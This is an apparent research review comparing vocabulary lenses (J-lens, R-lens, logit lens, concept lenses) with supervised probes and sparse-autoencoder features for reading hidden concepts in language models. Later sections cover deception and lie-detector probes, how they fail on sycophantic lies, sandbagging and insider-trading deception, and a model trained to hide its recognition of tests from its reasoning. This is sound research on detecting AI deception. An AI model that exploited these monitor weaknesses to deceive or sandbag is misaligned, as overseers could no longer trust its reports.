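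How much the J-lens adds to the logit lens also varies by model. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) tested models that run some of their layers repeatedly, asking them to think of a sport without naming it. One model wrote about a boot striking a sphere. At a middle layer, the J-lens gave the unnamed sport a probability of 54%, while the logit lens showed fragments of punctuation at around 0.1%. In another model, Huginn-0125, the logit lens already showed the right word everywhere, but weakly, and the J-lens made it stand out. These are single readings chosen as typical of each model, so they illustrate the difference but don't measure it.

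### GPT-2, where the J-lens lost

An independent replication on GPT-2 small got the opposite result, with the logit lens beating the J-lens at all 11 layers tested. On GPT-2 medium, the J-lens won at one of 23 layers, by a single rank. A coding error seems unlikely, because replacing the Jacobian with the identity matrix reproduced the logit lens exactly, and the computed slopes matched the measured effects of nudging the network.

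The 11-to-0 score comes from ranking the model's own next token on 60 prompts. The J-lens's median rank for that token was in the thousands in early layers, whereas the logit lens's stayed between 1 and 43. Gurnee and colleagues found the same order in Claude and do not claim that the J-lens predicts the next token well, so this result does not contradict their work.

A second measure, which is harder to dismiss, scored both lenses at layer 9 on how well they predicted the next five tokens. The J-lens is built from effects on present and later outputs, so it should be reasonably good at this. It scored 8 to 9 nats worse than the other lens at every distance, so it gave the true token a probability thousands of times lower. On GPT-2 medium the gap was 5 nats for the nearest token and about 7 for the others. If the J-lens measures what a model is disposed to write soon, it should not have done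 this much worse.

There are several reasons not to read too much into the size of the gap.

- Spreading probability evenly over GPT-2's vocabulary would cost 10.8 nats per token. Unless the logit lens was remarkably good at guessing words several places ahead, the J-lens did worse than an even spread, as a lens does when it is confident about the wrong words. A lens that listed unspoken concepts would also score badly here.
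- The fit was sensitive to the first few positions of each text, where activations can be extremely large. Leaving out the first 32 positions improved the J-lens's average rank in early layers from 8,320 to 408. It still lost at every layer.
- Layer 9 of 12 may be too late to look for effects on later tokens. Elie, in *J-space, open models*, found that these effects drop sharply at about 60–70% of the way through six other models. (Elie disclaims expertise and left most of the work to an AI agent.)

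More importantly, the replication did not test hidden concepts. It used GPT-2, the model on which nostalgebraist developed the logit lens, and that lens works unusually well on it. The replication is good evidence that the J-lens is not better for every model and purpose, but it does not show whether the J-lens would find Mars in GPT-2, or whether a model that small infers Mars at all.

### Common words can win without being read

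The same replication exposed a problem with scoring lenses by rank. GPT-2's final rescaling adds a learned constant vector, and multiplying this vector by the unembedding gives each token a bonus that is the same for every input and both lenses. In a sample of 300,000 tokens, this bonus had a correlation of 0.656 with the logarithm of token frequency. A lens that ignored the activation would therefore still rank commas and common words near the top, and the next token is often one of these.

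Both lenses did much worse without the bonus. At the first layer, the median rank of the correct token went from 43 to 910 for the logit lens and from 2,759 to 40,992 for the J-lens. A random ordering would put the correct token at about 25,000, so the J-lens's readings at that layer were systematically wrong. The J-lens still did worse than the logit lens at every layer, so frequency explains much of the two lenses' apparent skill in early layers, but not why the logit lens did better.

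When the replication kept only the largest 1% of the entries in the J-lens's matrix, the J-lens won at 7 of 11 layers. But only nine different words ever came first across the 60 prompts, all of them filler, which explains the apparent win.

Tests with a hidden concept are less vulnerable to this problem, because a fixed bonus cannot raise "Mars" only on prompts about Mars. It could still make a common concept such as "small" easier to recover than a rare one. The constant that caused the problem in GPT-2 is also missing from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen models that Gong and colleagues studied, because their final rescaling multiplies but does not add. Their unembeddings may still favour tokens with longer rows. A good check is to compare a word's rank on prompts that call for it with its rank on prompts that do not.

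### Reading the early layers

Blank and colleagues designed the R-lens to give clearer readings in early layers. It changes three of the steps the J-lens uses to pass gradients backwards through the network.

The first is the rescaling, which divides an activation by its own size. Doubling the activation leaves the result unchanged, so the slope along the activation's own direction is zero, even though the activation supplies the entire result. The R-lens treats the size as a constant, so this slope is no longer zero.

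The second is a multiplication in the feed-forward step, which combines two quantities computed from the same input $x$. If they are $ax$ and $bx$, their product is $abx^2$ and its slope is $2abx$. Multiplying the slope by the input gives $2abx^2$, twice the true product, so the R-lens halves the slope. The third is the function $z\,\sigma(z)$, where $\sigma(z)$ lies between 0 and 1 and scales $z$ down. The R-lens holds $\sigma(z)$ fixed at its current value when it takes the slope.

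With all three changes, slope times input equals what each of these steps produced. The R-lens is therefore closer to measuring how much of what is already in the activation reaches the output. It no longer measures the exact effect of a tiny change to the activation, which is what the J-lens measures.

Blank and colleagues tested both lenses on five of the six kinds of prompt, leaving out arithmetic. For multihop and multilingual prompts, they kept only questions that the model answered correctly. They also changed the score to the fraction of layers at which the concept is in the top ten, so a lens scores higher if the concept appears early. The R-lens scored higher on every model except the smallest of each of two architectures. Its lead grew with model size and was largest on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters.

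Some of the differences were large. At the misspelling "aganst", the R-lens ranked "against" first at layer 4, while the J-lens never showed it at that position. At "Verona", the R-lens ranked "Italy" first at around layer 5, while the J-lens ranked it below 1,000th. But most concepts that the R-lens finds early also appear in later layers, where the J-lens finds them too. Blank and colleagues consider their lens more useful for following a computation through the layers than for detecting whether a concept is present.

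Linear probes gave an estimate of how early a lens could succeed. They were trained to tell apart ten concepts of one kind, such as ten famous athletes, and the estimate was the first layer at which their accuracy reached 99%. The R-lens first showed the concepts closer to that layer than the J-lens did. For landmarks, the R-lens showed them before that layer, so the estimate is only a rough guide to when the information becomes available.

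### Concepts longer than one token

All these tests use concepts that happen to be single tokens. For longer ones, Gurnee and colleagues have their whole-word lens, which they call the template lens. To build it, they took about 12,700 common words and, for each word $w$, had Claude write short passages that lead up to it and stop just before it. The average activation at the end of those passages is $\mu_w$. The direction for the word is

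$$t_w = (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_w - \mu)$$

where $\mu$ is the average over all the passages, and $\Sigma$ describes how activations vary across them. Inverting $\Sigma$ plays down directions that vary a great deal whatever the word. The small constant $\lambda$ keeps the inversion stable.

On 126 multihop prompts with hidden concepts of one to four tokens, the J-lens's success fell sharply as the concepts got longer, while the template lens's stayed roughly constant. The two were about equally good at single-token concepts. The template lens's construction suggests why it sometimes skips ahead to the answer. Its average for "red" comes from passages where the model is about to write "red", so it includes whatever else tends to be active then. If Mars is often active then, an activation that contains only Mars will already partly match "red". A few words also ranked highly on many transcripts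 for no apparent reason, so the researchers deleted them from the list.

The same team's oracle lens replaces the fixed word list with a second model, trained to propose phrases whose template directions add up to roughly the activation. At most positions, these phrases looked like upcoming text. At "for k" in a piece of code, for example, the oracle continued the line. At line breaks and full stops, the phrases often looked more like commentary. Just before the return statement of a buggy function, they included "delete keys while iterating" and "TypeError: dictionary changed", which correctly describe the bug. When the researchers sampled continuations from the model being studied at that point, it wrote only the return statement. Whether a lens shows upcoming words or something else may therefore depend on where in the text it is used.

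Gong and colleagues' Concept Lens needs less compute. It takes tokens from the J-lens's or R-lens's ranked list as possible beginnings of phrases. Given the original prompt, the model completes each beginning, so "black" may become "black hole". Concept Lens then puts each phrase into a fixed text that tells the model to remember the concept and then states that Paris is the capital of France. Subtracting the usual activations from those during this unrelated sentence gives a direction for the phrase. Concept Lens scores each phrase by how well its direction matches the original activation after both have passed through the lens.

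To check the directions, Gong and colleagues split words that are normally one token, such as "airport", into two. They compared each resulting direction with the J-lens directions of 500 whole words. The right word was the closest match in at least 98% of cases for all five models. When they instead averaged the directions of the two pieces, the right word was the closest match in at most 67% of cases.

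The main test ran 2,400 prompts with hidden concepts several tokens long on five open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. The figures below are averages over the models. A concept counts as found if it reaches the top ten at any layer in a middle band that the researchers chose in advance.

| Method | Concept among the candidates | Concept in the top ten | Top ten if the concept is supplied |
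|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Lens with J-lens | 43.5% | 36.6% | 89.0% |
| Concept Lens with R-lens | 61.7% | 54.5% | 89.9% |
| Template lens | 25.7% | 21.7% | 74.0% |

Most of the difference in the middle column comes from the methods having different candidate concepts. The template lens used a list of 38,400 concepts, but only a quarter of the hidden concepts were on it, so 21.7% was close to the best it could do. Each method ranked in its top ten 84% to 88% of the hidden concepts that were among its candidates. The last column compares the scoring more fairly, and Concept Lens leads there by about 15 points. But someone who supplies the concept already suspects it, so the lens loses its main advantage over a supervised probe.

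Shuffling the rankings at random put the concept in the top ten less than 0.4% of the time, so chance does not explain these results. If false alarms were that rare, the odds that the model holds a concept would roughly halve when the R-lens version failed to list it (0.455/0.996), which is modest evidence of absence. The true hit rate may be higher because, as Gong and colleagues acknowledge, a model need not represent the concept that a prompt seems to require. However, random shuffling gives little information about false alarms among plausible phrases, which are the ones likely to mislead a reader.

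Paired prompts give a better idea of whether a lens reads concepts, because the two prompts share a phrase or an answer but differ in the concept involved. In one pair, the same phrase was sarcastic in one context and sincere in the other. "Humour or irony" ranked 3rd in the sarcastic version and 4,930th in the sincere one. In another pair, the model answered "Noor is the youngest" to two puzzles, one of which contradicted itself. The readout favoured "contradiction between the statements" for the contradictory puzzle and "youngest person" for the other.

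These are selected examples. The model also proposes its candidates after reading the prompt, so it could have picked up the contradiction from the text. To separate the effect of the text from that of the activation, Gong and colleagues kept the candidates and their directions fixed and replaced only the activation with one from the paired prompt. The ranking moved towards the other prompt's concept, so the scores do depend on the activation's contents.

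## Supervised probes on unnamed properties and on truth

The hidden concepts in these readout tests, such as Mars and a black hole, all have names, and the researchers chose them so that a lens could in principle find them. The sceptic's second premise concerns information that matches no output word. To test it, researchers need a property of this kind that the model clearly uses, and preferably a way to read activations without going through the vocabulary.

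### One passage, two questions

Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude short passages, each preceded by one of two questions. One asked for the next word of the passage. A good prediction has to fit properties of the text, such as its tense, but the model does not have to name them. The other question asked for the property itself. The researchers applied the J-lens at every token of the passage and counted the positions where the property's name reached the top ten. The passage was the same both times, so any difference in the counts was due to the question.

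The earlier example of "unacceptable" comes from this test, where the naming question made "adjective" appear at three positions. "Past" never appeared while Claude was continuing a past-tense passage, but it did when Claude was asked when the events took place. Four more passages tested dialect, register, grammatical number and tone. The property's name appeared at few or no positions when Claude was predicting a word, and at several when it was naming the property. Claude's predictions matched the property every time, such as when it continued a passage in British spelling with "colour".

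At least for part of speech, the word did not come from the wording of the naming question, because "What part of speech do you think the next word will be?" does not contain "adjective". Mentioning the word might have been enough to bring it into the lens, as mentioning a concept in the prompt was on most trials of a related experiment. Six passages, one for each property, can show that a model sometimes uses a property without its name appearing in the lens, but they are too few to estimate how often this happens.

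Some properties do appear in the J-lens even when the model isn't asked about them. Gurnee and colleagues also used eight passages whose language was obvious but never stated. The language's name appeared about as often when Claude was continuing the passage as when it was answering a question about the language. The line-length count, by contrast, behaved like tense. The researchers have no way to predict which properties will appear, so an auditor can't know in advance when a missing name means something. Asking the model about a property may make its name appear, but the lens is then reading a model that is answering a question about the property rather than just using it.

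### Imagined Python and real Python

In the paired-question test, the evidence that Claude was tracking tense came from its predictions. Gurnee and colleagues also used a probe to look for such properties directly. They took 24 snippets in each of four categories. Depending on the category, Claude had to imagine that JavaScript code was Python, that a present-tense sentence was in the past tense, that a noun was a verb, or that a lowercase word was in capitals. For comparison, Claude also read snippets that actually had the imagined property, such as Python code.

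Each probe was a difference of averages. The researchers subtracted the average activation on real examples without the property from the average on examples with it. They then took out the probe's J-space component $w_J$, the part that 25 J-lens token directions can reproduce:

$$w = \bar{h}_{\text{with}} - \bar{h}_{\text{without}}, \qquad w_\perp = w - w_J$$

Each activation $h$ gets the score $\langle w_\perp, h\rangle$. Because this score leaves out $w_J$, the probe can no longer succeed by reading much the same word directions as the lens. The table shows changes, in standard deviations, from a baseline with no instruction.

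| | Property's name in the J-lens | Probe without its J-space component |
|---|---|---|
| Claude imagines the property | Typically up by several | Within about 1 |
| The snippet really has the property | Up in some categories only | Up by 3 to 6 |

Real examples moved the probe, as expected, because the researchers built it from real examples. A sentence in the past tense raised the tense probe by six standard deviations, yet "past" stayed far down the lens's list. This seems to be the clearest case in Claude for the sceptic, because the property has a one-word name and a simple linear probe finds it easily. Conversely, instructing Claude to imagine Python raised "python" in the lens when the code contained no Python. The word seems to reflect what Claude was thinking about, while the probe reflects what it was reading, so an auditor who took the lens reading as a fact about the code would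 be wrong.

An ordinary probe keeps $w_J$, so it might well respond to imagined Python too, and the experiment therefore doesn't show that probes in general resist suggestion. Claude must also use tense somehow when it writes, but it might not do so through this direction.

### Training a probe for truth

Like tense, truth is a property of a whole statement, and tracking it would help a model predict text, since some kinds of document contain far more false statements than others. Truth matters more to auditors than tense does, because if a model's activations show whether it represents a statement as true, an auditor could compare them with the model's output.

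Burns and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for truth without using any labels. They wrote out each yes-or-no question twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no". Let $p^+$ and $p^-$ be the probabilities of truth that a linear probe gives to the two versions. Training minimises

$$(p^+ + p^- - 1)^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The squared sum is zero when the probabilities add up to 1, as they should if exactly one version is true. The minimum is small only when the probe gives one version a probability near 0, which rules out giving 0.5 to both.

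Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used labels instead. They collected simple true and false statements, for example about which country a city is in, and found that a single direction often separated the true ones from the false ones, including on topics the probe had not seen. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) rebuilt a probe of this type from their statements about cities and their Spanish-to-English translations, as one of eight earlier probes that it retested. All eight are linear, and they differ mainly in their training data. Some of them carry the name of deception probes although their training data really teaches them to detect lies. (A model can deceive with true statements, so the two are not equivalent.)

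Researchers usually score these probes by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive response scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Chance is 0.5, and a lower score means the probe tends to score honest responses higher. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained a probe on contrasting instructions to be honest and to deceive. It scored between 0.96 and 0.999 on strategic deception outside its training data, according to *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026).

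*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that such scores depend heavily on the kind of deception. Its probes on the open model Llama-3.3-70B scored above 0.95 on the kind of data they were trained on, and probes trained on any of five types of truth also worked on the other four. But they failed on sycophantic lies, where a model tells users what they want to hear, and on lies told under inverted expectations. A probe trained on the inverted kind scored about 0.28 on the ordinary types of truth. The directions for sycophancy and ordinary truth were more closely aligned in base models, which have not yet been trained to be chatbots. That training may move some of the information an auditor wants to a different direction.

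A probe can fail to transfer to new data even when the activations contain the information it was trained to detect. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) tested a deception probe on three new datasets, two based on an insider-trading scenario and one on sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). It then trained new probes on each dataset, using only the 100 directions in which activations varied most.

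| Dataset | Probe from other data | Probe from the same dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Insider trading, "confirm" | 0.874 | 0.936 |
| Insider trading, "report" | 0.706 | 0.950 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.869 |

Honest and deceptive responses were separable in all three datasets, but the direction the original probe had learned did not transfer. An auditor lacks labelled examples of the exact deception a model might practise, so the middle column is the relevant one in practice. A probe that detects no deception is therefore weak evidence of honesty, for much the same reason that a lens that does not show a concept is weak evidence that the concept is absent.

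### What a probe may be reading instead

Older objections to probing apply even when accuracy is high. One is that the probe may learn the task itself rather than detect what the model already represents. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a check called a control task. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. The model's representations should not encode random labels, so any success must come from the probe memorising which word has which label. A flexible probe can score well on both tasks, so the useful measure is the gap between its accuracy on the real task and its accuracy on the control task.

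A control task detects memorising, but not whether a probe has learned something that merely correlates with the label. Levinstein and Herrmann, in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, found that truth probes often failed on negated statements. A probe that classifies "Paris is in France" correctly but not "Paris is not in France" has presumably learned something other than truth. They also argued that the conditions Burns and colleagues impose do not single out truth. A probe for "most people would agree with this" would satisfy those conditions about as well, since most people who agree with a statement reject its negation.

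*Rift* (2026) trained a probe to detect lies in the small open model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, using 12 facts in each of three subjects. The probe transferred between subjects with a perfect AUROC of 1.000. However, every prompt that asked for a lie opened with the same invitation to play a fiction game, while every honest prompt was a short direct question. The paper acknowledges that the probe may just have recognised the game.

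*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) found a similar problem by checking the labels. Between 29% and 41% of the examples labeled deceptive may have contained no deception, because the model gave the correct answer despite being told to lie. The probe scored these examples the same as real lies, so it had apparently learned to detect the instruction to deceive, whether or not the model followed it.

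The example in *The Truth Was Never Gone* is the most relevant to the comparison with lenses. If a truth probe is trained only on conversations in which the model answers truthfully, the true answer is always the one the model is about to give, so the probe can learn either and perform equally well. When the model lies, the two answers differ. Probes trained this way scored close to zero at the final layer once the model was deceptive, ranking nearly everything backwards. Probes trained on a mixture of truthful and deceptive conversations scored 1.000 at the same layer. This held even for a model that had learned from rewards to answer falsely in every trial, and the experiment randomised the code in which the model had to answer.

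So the information about truth was present, but the failed probes had been reading the model's upcoming answer. Sceptics make the same criticism of vocabulary lenses. A probe has no built-in tie to the output, but it can acquire one from its training data. This is easier to fix in a probe, because researchers can add training examples in which truth and output differ. The tuned lens cannot be fixed this way, because its training target is the output itself.

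### Why a false sentence need not bring up "false"

"True" and "false" are each a single token, so a vocabulary lens can show them directly, which it can't do for "event horizon". One might therefore expect the lens to show "false" whenever a model processes a statement it represents as untrue.

The J-lens may not show "false" when Claude reads a false statement, partly because the lens averages over many texts. A sense of falsehood favours different words in different texts, and "false" is seldom one of them. A novel continues the story, and an advertisement that exaggerates moves on to the price. "False" is also a common value in computer code, where it has nothing to do with lying. Similarly, the word "past", which is also a single token, stayed low in the lens's rankings while Claude read past-tense sentences.

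This argument shows only that the word need not appear, and in some settings it does. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train a model to believe any statement placed between special tags in its instructions. To tell whether the trained model believed these statements or was only playing along, they counted how many of the J-lens's top ten tokens came from a list of words for falsehood and confusion (15 in English, 35 in Chinese, and their variants).

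In the original Qwen3-8B, false statements clearly evoked words for falsehood. An average of 0.53 such words appeared across the middle layers just after a false statement, compared with 0.007 after a true one. For simple false statements from Marks and Tegmark's collection, the average was 1.46 inside the tags and 1.74 without them.

The count probably depends on the setting. A chatbot has reason to comment on a dubious fact in its instructions, and Sutradhar and Roger took the Chinese words on their list from the model's own written reasoning. The model was therefore likely to write these words soon, and the J-lens is supposed to detect such words. For the same model, the count might be much lower if the false sentence appeared in the middle of a novel.

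The researchers then trained the model on synthetic documents about thousands of tagged statements, each document written as though its statement were true. The count fell to 0.013 for false statements, about the same as the 0.010 for true ones. Training might only have moved the representation where the old lens could not read it, so they also refitted the lens on the trained model, and the result held. They suggest that the model was no longer treating the statements as false.

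That reading is reasonable, but the evidence on tense suggests another. The training documents never questioned the tagged statements, so the model may have lost its tendency to comment on the falsehood while still tracking it, as Claude tracks tense without the word "past". In that case, neither version of the lens would show anything. A truth probe on the same activations, trained on a suitable mixture of examples, would help distinguish these possibilities.

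The models' behaviour offers a partial check on the word count. When a user challenged the trained model twice, it stuck to the false statement in 47% of conversations, compared with 0.6% for the original model. A further round of training, which penalised the model for citing the tags, raised this to 55%. With this extra training, the model tended to give up statements more easily if they evoked more falsehood words, with a rank correlation of −0.37, compared with 0.03 without it. The word count therefore separates a model that rejects the statements from one that accepts them, but it is much less reliable as a measure of how firmly a model holds a particular statement.

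Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, provide a smaller example from Minerva-7B-Instruct, a model trained on Italian and English. They compared pairs of prompts such as "1 + 3 makes five. Do you confirm?" and the same prompt with "four". For each prompt, they subtracted the highest J-lens score among disagreeing words ("false", "wrong", "no") from the highest among agreeing words ("true", "right"). Over 20 pairs designed to tempt the model into agreeing with a false claim, this margin was 1.1 points lower on the false version (p = 0.002). But the request for confirmation makes "no" a natural next word, so this again shows that the lens picks up a verdict when the prompt calls for one. They found no clear difference on ten pairs about deception and manipulation, though a sample that small could easily miss one.

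### Looking for the right answer

Researchers can also use a lens to study truth by looking for the correct answer instead of the word "false". In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave models a series of worked examples with wrong labels, followed by a new question. At each layer, they used the logit lens to compare the scores of the permitted labels. In the early layers, the correct label scored highest about as often as it did after correct examples. Beyond a certain layer, accuracy dropped as the model started to follow the pattern of wrong answers. They traced part of the drop to a few attention heads in the later layers that copy from the false examples.

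The lens thus found a correct answer that the model did not output. The readings do not show whether the model represented the examples as false, since it may have computed a sensible answer before the pattern in the examples had any effect. The method also requires knowing the possible answers in advance, because the correct label only has to rank above the other labels and may be far from the top of the full vocabulary ranking.

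*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) adapted the idea to lying. In its 16 scenarios, a model given honest or deceptive instructions must say whether a customer is entitled to something. The paper subtracts the J-lens score for "no" from the score for "yes", both at the end of the question and at the first word of the answer. Comparing the two results can show whether the model favours the true answer while reading and drops it when it starts to write, even if no word for lying appears in the lens.

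Davide and Collovà's main experiment applied this approach to false premises. They took 25 facts and put a false version of each into a prompt in five ways. The most effective way was to include the falsehood in a question about something else, such as "How many inhabitants does London, capital of France, have?" Minerva went along with 18 of the 25 falsehoods in this form. When the prompt stated the falsehood openly, for example as a claim from a made-up source, Minerva went along with only one to four. Like Claude with the part of speech, the model produced the information when the question required it.

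Minerva made 29 errors across all 125 prompts. In 25 of them, the J-lens's top ten included the true name (Paris, in this example) at some point between 61% and 94% of the way through the network. Davide and Collovà conclude that the model knew the truth and suppressed it.

That may be too strong, because the readings are good evidence that the right name was available but much weaker evidence that the model had represented the premise as false. The phrase "capital of France" calls up Paris by association, whether or not the model has detected an error. The true name first entered the top ten at a median depth of 16%. At that depth, on a question about the Mona Lisa, the lens listed several rival painters, which looks more like a set of associations than a judgment about the premise. A model that answers with London's population may also have ignored the error without accepting it as true.

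### Lens against probe

Few studies directly compare a lens with a probe on truth or deception. Davide and Collovà did so on Minerva's 29 errors. Their probe was a logistic regression trained on 640 prompts about 64 other facts. They paired each false premise with a true one that differed only in the name, so the probe could not succeed by detecting the prompt's style.

| Method | Detections in 29 errors | False alarms in 20 true premises |
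|---|---|---|
| J-lens | 25 | Not measured |
| Logit lens | 21 | Not measured |
| Probe at layer 28 | 14 | 5 |
| Probe at its best layer, 10 | 18 | 4 |

The J-lens's lead over the probe was statistically significant at layer 28 (p = 0.013) but not at the probe's best layer (p = 0.12). Its lead over the logit lens could also be due to chance. The two lenses differed in four cases, all of them close, with the true name at rank 8 or 9 in one lens and between 17 and 21 in the other.

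Unfortunately, the two methods were tested on different tasks. The lens had to list a name that the researchers already knew, at any layer within a band. The probe had to classify the premise as true or false without being given the truth. The experiment gives no false-alarm rate for the lens, so its score of 25 out of 29 is hard to interpret. The probe provides modest but usable evidence. At its best layer, it detected 62% of the false premises and raised a false alarm on 20% of the true ones, so a positive result roughly triples the odds that the premise is false, and a negative result roughly halves them.

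Davide and Collovà also removed directions from Minerva's activations on the 25 errors where the lens had found the true name. Removing the J-lens direction for the false name ("London") corrected the answer in 11 cases and made it worse in three. Removing a random direction or the probe's direction corrected none. They take this as proof that a probe can read a property accurately without identifying what causes the model's answer.

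The general point is sound, but this test demonstrates it poorly. They removed the probe's direction between layers 19 and 29, where the probe was only about 61% accurate, compared with 77% at layer 10. More importantly, there was no reason to expect a correction, because if the direction represents the premise as false, removing it should make the model less likely to object. A fairer test would remove the direction on prompts where Minerva does correct the falsehood and check whether the corrections stop. They ran a test of this kind for the lens. On 116 prompts that the model answered truthfully, removing the direction for the true name made that name disappear from 99 answers.

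The study closest to a fair comparison of probes and the J-lens tests a different property, whether a model has recognised that it is being tested. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) trained the open model Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it recognised a test, and not to mention testing in its written reasoning. They used the sign to label every run, then tried to predict the label from earlier activations with ten probes and 22 ways of scoring evaluation-related words in the J-lens. They built all of these methods on the original model, without any information about what the sign meant. The table gives AUROCs for the best method of each kind, just before the model started its reasoning.

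| Prompts | J-lens | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat (real user conversations) | 0.821 | 0.794 |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 0.777 | 0.850 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.657 | 0.512 |
| Triggers | 0.516 | 0.527 |
| Median | 0.717 | 0.661 |

The lens scores slightly higher, but it had 22 chances to produce a good score and the probe had ten. A different J-lens readout that followed Anthropic's choice of words had a median of only 0.531. The BBH scores are also suspect, because those prompts begin with "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicts the sign with an AUROC of 0.973. Donnelly and colleagues conclude that neither method is reliable, even though their model relied on conspicuous cues, which a deployed model might not do.

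One of their probes also shows the reverse of what Davide and Collovà claim for theirs. It was no better than chance as a detector, with a median of 0.485, but adding its direction to the model's activations raised the share of answers containing the sign from 5% to 41% on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. Pushing the activations the other way lowered the share to 0.2%. Evidently, a direction can change whether a model behaves as though it is being tested, even when it is almost useless for detecting whether the model had already noticed a test.

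## How many sparse-autoencoder features have a readable word

The probe experiments looked for tense, truth and evaluation awareness, which researchers had chosen in advance, so they can't show how much of a model's content has no word in a lens. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its dictionary of features without labels, which makes a rough count possible. Gurnee and colleagues estimated how many of Claude's SAE features each align with a few words in the J-lens.

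### Scoring a feature by its peaks

An SAE feature is a direction $d$ in activation space, so a lens can read it in the same way as an activation. Multiplying $d$ by the J-lens matrix and the unembedding gives a score $s_w$ for every token $w$. If the feature stands for something with a name, a few tokens should score far above the rest. Gurnee and colleagues measure this with the excess kurtosis of the scores, $\kappa$:

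$$s = W_U J_\ell\, d, \qquad \kappa = \frac{\frac{1}{V}\sum_w (s_w-\bar s)^4}{\left(\frac{1}{V}\sum_w (s_w-\bar s)^2\right)^2} - 3$$

Here $V$ is the number of tokens and $\bar s$ is their average score. Scores that follow a bell curve have a $\kappa$ of 0. A few extreme scores can make $\kappa$ large because of the fourth power. In a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, for example, five tokens about 26 standard deviations above the average would raise $\kappa$ from 0 to about 21.

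One feature in Claude, automatically labeled "numeric constraints and ranges", has a $\kappa$ of 20.9, higher than 99.9% of features. Its top tokens are forms of "limit", such as "limits", "Limit" and "lím". It fires (has a strength above zero) on phrases such as "strictly positive" and "restricted by a half-plane", where the model is not about to write "limit". This is evidence against the claim that a lens can only show upcoming output.

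A feature can also have a high $\kappa$ because it drives the next token. For example, a feature that promotes "edly" after "crook" would have a sharp peak that revealed only the next word piece. Gurnee and colleagues call such features motor features, and they classify a feature as motor if the actual next token is among its top ten J-lens tokens in more than 10% of its strongest activations.

This rule is strict enough to exclude a "limit" feature if the word came next just 11% of the time. But it checks only the next token, so a feature for a rhyme planned several words ahead could pass as non-motor. The remaining features may therefore represent later tokens as well as concepts the model never writes.

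At the other extreme, a feature that fires on the loop variable in code that counts down has a $\kappa$ of 0.3. Its top J-lens tokens are unrelated to loops or counting.

### About 15% at the peak

Most features resemble the loop variable more than "limit". In a dictionary of a million features from halfway through the network, most have a low $\kappa$, with a long tail of sharply peaked ones. The share that passes a kurtosis threshold starts to rise about a third of the way through the network, where J-lens readings stop being mostly noise. Excluding motor features, the share peaks at about 15% of the dictionary. The tail has no obvious cutoff, so a different threshold could change this figure considerably.

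The 15% figure also gives every feature equal weight, however often it fires. Gurnee and colleagues found that readable features fire more strongly than average but less often, at least in the later part of the range where the J-lens works well. In those layers, readable features would typically make up a smaller share of the features active at one position than of the whole dictionary, but each would contribute more, on average, than other active features.

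Tests with known hidden concepts are a better guide than the 15% figure to how often a lens shows a nameable concept the model holds. An auditor worried about blackmail isn't drawing features at random, and blackmail, like "limit", is easier to name than a loop variable. The census is more useful for showing that a list of words leaves out most of the dictionary's features.

There is some evidence that $\kappa$ tracks a real difference inside the model. Gurnee and colleagues put feature directions through the next feed-forward step and measured how much the step amplified them compared with random directions. The step amplified the features with the highest $\kappa$ most, and it amplified the half with the lowest $\kappa$ hardly more than random directions.

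They also compared the features with neurons, the individual units of the feed-forward step. They sorted the features into six groups by $\kappa$, sampled 2,000 from each, and found the sampled feature that best matched each neuron's input weights. In some layers, the best match came from the top group for 42% of neurons and from the bottom group for 6%. By chance, each group would supply the best match for about 17% of neurons.

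Many parts of the network therefore seem to read from the directions that have words. But part of this result may come from how J-lens directions are computed. They are derived from average slopes through these same feed-forward steps, so the steps are likely to amplify features aligned with them.

In the early part of the useful range, the network amplified the highest-$\kappa$ features even more than it amplified the J-lens directions. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that these features may be closer to the directions the model uses, because each J-lens direction must correspond to a single token.

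### Is the rest only bookkeeping?

Gurnee and colleagues describe the low-$\kappa$ features as mostly syntactic and surface-level bookkeeping. Besides the loop-variable feature, their examples include one for the first digit of a page range in a citation ($\kappa$ of 0.5) and one for section headers in academic papers (0.3). They say such features "encode no nameable concept".

That seems too strong, because each of these features has a clear description in a short phrase, and "header" is an ordinary word. But a model is unlikely to produce the word "header" when it reads a header, just as it is unlikely to produce "past" when it reads a past-tense sentence. So a low $\kappa$ may mean that the model isn't disposed to produce a feature's name, even if a good name exists.

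The examples also don't establish how much abstract content is in the unreadable majority. Concepts with no token of their own, such as "contradiction between the statements", could end up there, and so could a sense of falsehood, whose effects tend to cancel in the J-lens. (A concept with a long name can also pass the test on a fragment, as photosynthesis might with "phot".)

Other features may work by directing attention. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) separates a feature's links to tokens from its effects on attention. A feature can change which earlier text a position attends to, or make later positions more likely to attend to that one. It can do either without matching a recognisable token on the input or output side. A ranking of words would miss this function even if the function were easy to describe.

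The share of features also doesn't equal the share of concepts. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* argues that models often represent things along curves, and that each SAE feature captures only part of a curve. A quantity such as the length of a line might therefore take up many features, while "limit" takes up one. If unreadable concepts are more often spread across many features, the unreadable 85% of features would represent less than 85% of the concepts.

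### What makes a feature fire, and what it promotes

The census compares automatic labels, which usually come from texts that make a feature fire, with lens readings, which show the words the feature promotes. When the two disagree, the lens may have failed, or the feature may respond to one thing and promote another.

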